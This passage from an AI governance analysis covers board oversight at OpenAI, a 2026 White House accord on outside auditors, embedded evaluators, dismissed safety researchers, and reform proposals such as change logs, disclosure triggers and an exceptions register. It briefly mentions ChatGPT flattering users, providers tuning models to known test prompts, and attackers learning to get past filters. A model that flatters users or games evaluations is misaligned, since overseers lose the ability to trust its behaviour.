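Florida's complaint quotes later testimony by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, who had sent the board memos accusing Altman of deception. Sutskever came to think that OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman stayed away. The directors had the legal authority to fire him, but the staff and Microsoft could make the decision too damaging to keep. Any board that wanted to punish a popular chief executive would have to consider the same danger.

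The board's trouble began with the information it received, because directors mostly learn about a company from the people they supervise. A misleading report can stop them from asking the right question. If the GPT-4 allegation is accurate, asking for documents is a partial remedy, since that is how the directors learned that approvals were missing.

The departing directors insisted on an independent investigation of Altman's conduct. Woo and Palazzolo described the investigation as exonerating him. According to people quoted in Florida's complaint, nobody wrote a report. If so, later directors had to rely on oral briefings. One source disputes that all of them were briefed. Outsiders can't tell whether the investigators found the allegations false or thought them insufficient to justify removing him.

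### A promise to the White House

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. One of the accord's four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", as quoted in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026).

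The accord now has deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work before they know which standards to apply.

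A company that misses the deadline would break a public promise to the president, but the accord is voluntary and carries no fine. The government could still put pressure on the company by refusing to buy its AI models, and its dispute with Anthropic showed that it is willing to exclude a supplier. That pressure depends on an administration's priorities, so it is less predictable than a penalty written into law.

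Koch and co-authors, who support whistleblowers at AI companies, argue that self-policing lets a company share what it wants and hide the rest. They point out that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it, and refused to answer questions from members of Congress about further incidents. This is a good reason not to rely on the accord alone. But the accord could put auditors in place a year or more before Illinois requires them, and an auditor with proper access might have found some of those incidents sooner.

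### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders already have much closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

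OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators can learn things that a state attorney general might need years of litigation to uncover, and can question the staff who built a system. But they can't fine a company or stop a release. Their main power is to publish, so the redaction rules matter. A company has good reason to remove details that would help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards. The risk of removing too much is greater at OpenAI, because "confidential information" could describe almost anything a company hasn't announced, including an embarrassing finding. How much either company removes in practice will matter more than how its rules are worded.

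Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is accurate about access but not about authority. Examiners work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, and the bank can't remove them. METR is there because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator who wants to keep that access may hesitate to write a harsh report, even if nobody at the company asks for changes. But a company that expelled METR after a critical report would have to explain itself to customers, journalists and regulators.

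A customer's private terms would probably come up only if they weakened a safeguard under review, since these arrangements aren't mainly meant to cover exceptions for particular customers.

### What protects an employee who speaks up?

Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Employees are often the first to know that an executive has skipped a test or ignored a warning. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists stronger whistleblower protection among the law's main provisions. The law bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who work on severe risks and report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

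The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. An employee who tells a journalist or a private evaluator the same thing can't rely on this part of the law. The protection also doesn't clearly help someone who objects to a decision that is merely unwise, such as launching a model after a week of lawful but rushed testing.

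### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later, it added that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune, but it gave no details and did not link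 the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight committees. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also described a separate reason for the dismissal.

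| Researcher | Reason OpenAI reportedly gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening the message by accident within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details, and coordinated with executives and board members |

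All the reasons in the table come from the researchers. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason aloud and not in writing, so there may be no document to confirm it. OpenAI has asked the public to accept an investigation it hasn't published. It may be protecting confidential information or its staff's privacy, but outsiders can't judge whether the evidence supports its decision.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a written rule that colleagues often ignored, or OpenAI might have begun enforcing a rule more strictly without telling them. According to the letter, the investigation was without precedent, "internal policies were being developed in real time", and conduct "considered normal last month" could now lead to sudden dismissal. If so, the employees had the same problem as a customer whose provider changes the rules without notice, but with their jobs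 at stake. Wang's case is different because it depends on whether she opened the email by accident and reported it promptly, which OpenAI's records could probably show.

SB 53 might not protect any of them. The law doesn't cover disclosures to METR, so Korbak's conversations with METR wouldn't qualify on their own. Balesni spoke to executives and directors, who are closer to the recipients the law covers. But he describes coordinating a commitment between companies to keep models' reasoning understandable, which is different from reporting a specific danger or violation.

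OpenAI had made similar dismissals before. In 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported. Two similar episodes don't prove that OpenAI targets critics. Safety staff handle some of the company's most sensitive material and talk to outsiders more than most engineers do, so they have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules.

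The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or limit what outside auditors could see. OpenAI did not end that work, since METR was one of the four groups it admitted in November. It is harder to tell whether auditors can see less, because employees may no longer feel safe answering an evaluator's questions, even if the evaluator has permission to speak to them.

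## Which reforms are proposed, and what are the objections?

Auditors and evaluators can check a company only against existing rules and records, most of which AI companies still write themselves. Researchers have proposed remedies ranging from fuller changelogs to licensed private regulators. Few of these proposals deal with exceptions for particular customers, and aviation offers a better model for those.

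### Listing every change

California and EU rules already call for companies to explain changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu would also require them to list each changed commitment and state whether it became stricter or looser. A company could no longer simply report that it had made its safeguards less prescriptive and leave readers to work out which commitments it had relaxed.

Zhu's figures support asking for a list of changes rather than just a longer explanation. In a small sample, companies that published more separate items tended to leave a smaller share of their changes unidentified, and the length of the account mattered less. The duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have helped much by itself. On the strict measure, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions before California's law took effect, and 67% in the five after it.

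Zhu would accept a marked-up copy as a list of changes, but companies should also flag which changes are material. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, including two that its written accounts didn't fully identify. But the copy didn't make the direction of two of the five clear. In a heavily reworded document, a reader could also miss an important deletion among hundreds of harmless edits.

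Companies and critics will still disagree about what is material, but a list would make omissions easier to prove, because a critic could point to a specific commitment missing from it. This works only if old versions stay online, which the early texts of Anthropic's compliance framework did not. The duty wouldn't help when a company reinterprets a rule without rewriting it, as critics say OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also wouldn't stop a company from openly loosening a promise.

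### Three triggers for disclosure or new tests

Abraham and Bucknall address changes to the system rather than the policy. They want to replace vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
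| Behaviour | Answers to a large set of prompts drift past a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools or computing budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would fill the largest gap, because current duties mostly concern the model itself. It would have covered the altered system prompts behind Grok's failures and the rerouting of emotional conversations in ChatGPT, but not the bugs that degraded Claude in 2025, because Anthropic couldn't log faults it didn't know about. The behaviour trigger might have caught those bugs, but only if the prompts tested the behaviour that had changed. A standard set of prompts could miss flattery, for example, as OpenAI's launch tests did.

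Abraham and Bucknall concede that a provider could tune its model to known prompts and let it drift on others. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, so someone would still have to decide how much drift to allow.

Companies would probably object to the cost and the loss of flexibility. Abraham and Bucknall reply that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have to disclose changes and sometimes repeat tests. That shows such rules are possible, though a system prompt is much easier to change than an aircraft part. The component trigger seems the best place to start, because a provider knows when it has edited a prompt and doesn't need to measure drift first. The resulting log could fill with trivial entries, so users would need a way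 to find the important ones.

Outsiders would also need permission to check the results. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest, perhaps on condition that researchers publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

### A version record in every response

Facchini proposes labeling each response with the model the customer requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the configuration. The subscriber who had to search detailed logs to discover that GPT-5.2 was answering would have seen it immediately. A business could repeat its bias audit after a changed fingerprint, a redirect or a retirement notice, instead of waiting for the year to end.

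A record that gave only the model's name could fail to show real changes. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, but the name in its responses did not change. Facchini ran the test only once each time, so the rise could be ordinary variation, but an auditor who saw only the name would have had no reason to check. The provider also writes the record, so customers would have to trust the provider unless secure hardware signed each response.

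Fingerprints create the opposite problem, because they can change so often that a full audit after each change would be impractical. A quick statistical test could first check whether the model's answers had changed, with a full audit only if they had.

Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a group. The preference for elite founders appeared in 33 of 36 combinations of model and start-up pitch, but its size varied widely. Only a finding about the preference's direction could therefore remain useful after the provider retired a particular model. Regulators would also need more than one measure, as the DeepSeek results showed.

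### Who should write the standards?

All of these proposals would let companies keep writing their own safety promises, so a company could list every change and record every version while promising very little. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California's law sets no minimum standards and does not require companies to reduce a catastrophic risk they find in a model already on sale.

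The policy analyst Dean Ball sees the lack of prescribed standards as arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary of his case, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should lead. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experiment. A poor rule could oblige companies to keep running a test that no longer measures anything useful.

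Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical details, but doesn't think the companies should either. In US accounting, a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar board for AI could have decided whether OpenAI's framework was ambiguous, or whether xAI's honesty limit covered coding models. Its job would be harder than the accounting board's, because experts still disagree about how to measure many of the risks.

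In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that several private regulators compete. A government would set an outcome, such as an acceptably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators to work out how to achieve that outcome, and companies would have to buy the services of one of them. The government would audit the regulators and could refuse to license those that failed. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

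Hadfield and Clark don't want to leave the job to existing industry standards bodies, because many AI standards involve political choices. People disagree about what makes a hiring algorithm fair, whereas everyone agrees that a steamboat's boiler shouldn't explode. Hadfield and Clark also had to pay about $2,500 to read fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

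A private regulator that depends on its clients' fees has a reason to go easy on them. Government audits are supposed to prevent this. *Both eyes open* (2023) models such a market, and the incentives that government sets for the regulators are central to its result. Audits could work well for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but much less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, because lax and strict regulators would all have perfect records until it did.

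Ball's alternative, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also relies on licensed private bodies, but companies could choose whether to join. Those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they broke the body's rules or behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball therefore accepts outside standards and disagrees with Hadfield and Clark mostly about whether joining should be compulsory. This incentive to join would make it harder for victims to win compensation. If OpenAI had held this protection, people suing over the Florida State University shooting might have had to prove recklessness or something similar to win.

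### A public register of exceptions

Even good safety standards might not reveal who has been exempted from them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with this by publishing exemptions from its rules. Under eCFR's *General Rulemaking Procedures*, an applicant must identify the rule and explain why an exemption would benefit the public. The applicant must also show that the exemption wouldn't reduce safety, or that other measures would keep flights as safe as the rule does.

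The FAA normally publishes a summary of a petition for exemption and allows about 20 days for comments. In June 2026, FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; ASJR Aviation LLC* (2026) invited comments until July 6. The agency puts its decision in a public docket, and a refused applicant has 60 days to ask for reconsideration. Anyone can search past exemptions by company or regulation, according to FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*. The docket also saved the Department of Transportation the cost of printing the decisions in the Federal Register.

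Publishing exemption requests gives outsiders a chance to object before a decision. In December 2023, Boeing sought to exempt its new 737 Max 7 from a standard meant to stop part of the engine housing from overheating and breaking off (Associated Press, 2024). Senator Tammy Duckworth objected that safety would depend on pilots remembering to switch off the anti-ice system (*Duckworth Urges FAA to Deny Boeing’s Brazen Request*, 2024). Boeing withdrew the request days after her objection, in January 2024 (Bloomberg News, *Boeing Pulls Max 7 Safety Waiver Request in Bow to Pressure*, 2024). A panel had blown off another Boeing jet earlier that month, so the company might have faced much less pressure at another time.

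Duckworth also wrote that two Max models already in service had the same flaw. A register covers only exceptions that someone has to request, so it can miss a danger that existing approvals allow.

An AI register could use the format of the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026), which lets a Pittsburgh electricity company fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The AI entry below is invented.

| Field | The drone waiver | A possible AI entry |
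|---|---|---|
| Rule | Four rules, including the one on keeping drones in sight | The block on writing exploits |
| Customer | The company, with a named person responsible | Security-testing firms: 140 approved and 60 refused this quarter |
| Reason | The company has adequate protections against the risks | Testers need working exploits to prove that a flaw is serious |
| Conditions | Thirty, including a limit of four drones per pilot and no night flights | The system owner's written permission, background checks and monitoring |
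| Approver | The FAA's Emerging Technologies Division | The company's head of safeguards |
| Expiry | April 30, 2030, unless the FAA cancels it sooner | After one year, or sooner if the firm breaks a condition |

The AI entry gives only totals for a class of customer, so outsiders could see how often a company relaxes a rule, and on what terms, without learning which accounts have access. A similar entry for defence customers would have shown how much looser the Pentagon's terms were than Anthropic's help page suggested.

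Consulting the public on every application would be far too slow. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking* requires applications 120 days in advance, while Anthropic aims to decide some within two days. But the FAA can skip public comment when it has granted identical exemptions before. An AI company could likewise consult the public on each new type of exception, then publish only totals for later exceptions of that type.

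The comparison is weakest on independence, because the FAA grants exemptions to companies it regulates, while an AI company would be excusing customers from its own rules and writing the entries itself. A regulator would need the power to check the entries against the company's records. Companies might also loosen a rule for everyone so that nobody needed an exception. Zhu's duty would expose such a change if it covered usage policies as well as safety frameworks, but neither reform would help much if a rule were so vague that almost anything complied.

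### When is secrecy justified?

The best reason to withhold details is that attackers could use them. If a company announced exactly which biology questions its filter had stopped catching, it would show the people the filter was meant to stop how to get past it. But Anthropic has published the date of a biology classifier update without revealing how to get past it. A company can tell the public the date and general purpose of a change and let a regulator or trusted evaluator examine the details in confidence.

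Urgent repairs justify a delay in announcing a change. If OpenAI had needed permission to change ChatGPT's system prompt after it noticed the model was flattering users, the harm would have lasted longer. The FAA can issue an emergency rule without asking for comments first, but it publishes its reasons with the rule. An AI company could fix a fault immediately and report it within a few days, leaving out any details that attackers could still exploit.

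Commercial confidentiality is a good reason to withhold prices, product plans and sometimes a customer's name, but a poor reason to hide which safety rule the company relaxed. The FAA keeps proprietary information filed with public comments out of the public docket, but adds a note that it has received it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California similarly lets developers redact trade secrets and information about cybersecurity or national security from their frameworks. Outsiders can then at least see that something is missing and ask whether the omission is reasonable.

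Classified work may justify complete secrecy from the public, because merely disclosing that an exception exists could reveal an operation. Such work is also the hardest to oversee, because the government is the customer. A confidential report to the agency that requested the exception would provide no check, so the report would have to go to someone independent who has a security clearance, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general. Companies can often still publish the general terms, as OpenAI did when it released extracts from its Pentagon contract.

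None of these reasons justifies telling nobody outside the company. A better reason for not reporting a change is that it is trivial, as with a spelling correction or a server replacement that doesn't affect the AI's answers. Reporting trivial changes would make the important ones harder to notice.

Confidential reporting has its own weakness, because the public can't tell whether the regulator reads the reports. From 2027, California will publish anonymised summaries of AI incident reports, according to the Reason Foundation. A regulator could publish similar summaries of confidential exceptions, stating how many were reported, which rules they relaxed and how many it challenged.
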